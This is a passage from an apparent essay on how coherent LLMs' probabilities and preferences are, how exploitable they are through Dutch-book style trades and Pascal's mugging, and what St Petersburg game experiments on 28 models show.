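How coherent and exploitable a model is depends heavily on whether it sees all the offers together. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it did, and a model that remembers an earlier trade can refuse to reverse it at a loss. Someone who opens a separate conversation for each bet removes this protection. Developers could keep a record of a model's commitments that is shared across conversations, though *Revealed Rationality* notes that it is unclear whether a model should give the same probabilities when playing different roles.

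*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, and can therefore always be exploited. No program is perfectly coherent about arithmetic either, so developers would learn more by measuring how much an exploiter with limited time and money could take from such a system.

Consistency could make an agent more vulnerable to some kinds of exploitation. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits a model's utility for N lives or other goods very well. A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit. The logarithm of a googolplex is about 2.3 × 10^100, so an agent that had this utility function and consistently weighted it by probability would pay a Pascal's mugger who promised to save a googolplex lives, even if it gave the promise only a 10^(−16) chance of being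 true. The experiments don't show that any model would do this, because they tested far smaller numbers and a bounded curve might fit the same choices equally well.

The St Petersburg game comes closer to testing such cases. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on it and concluded that they can give cautious, human-like answers without reasoning about the risk as people do. A model could offer little for a ticket because its utility is bounded, because it ignores small probabilities or because it has read about the paradox, and these causes would lead to different behaviour if a mugger told it a new story. Coherence would not protect a model against threats like Alice's either.
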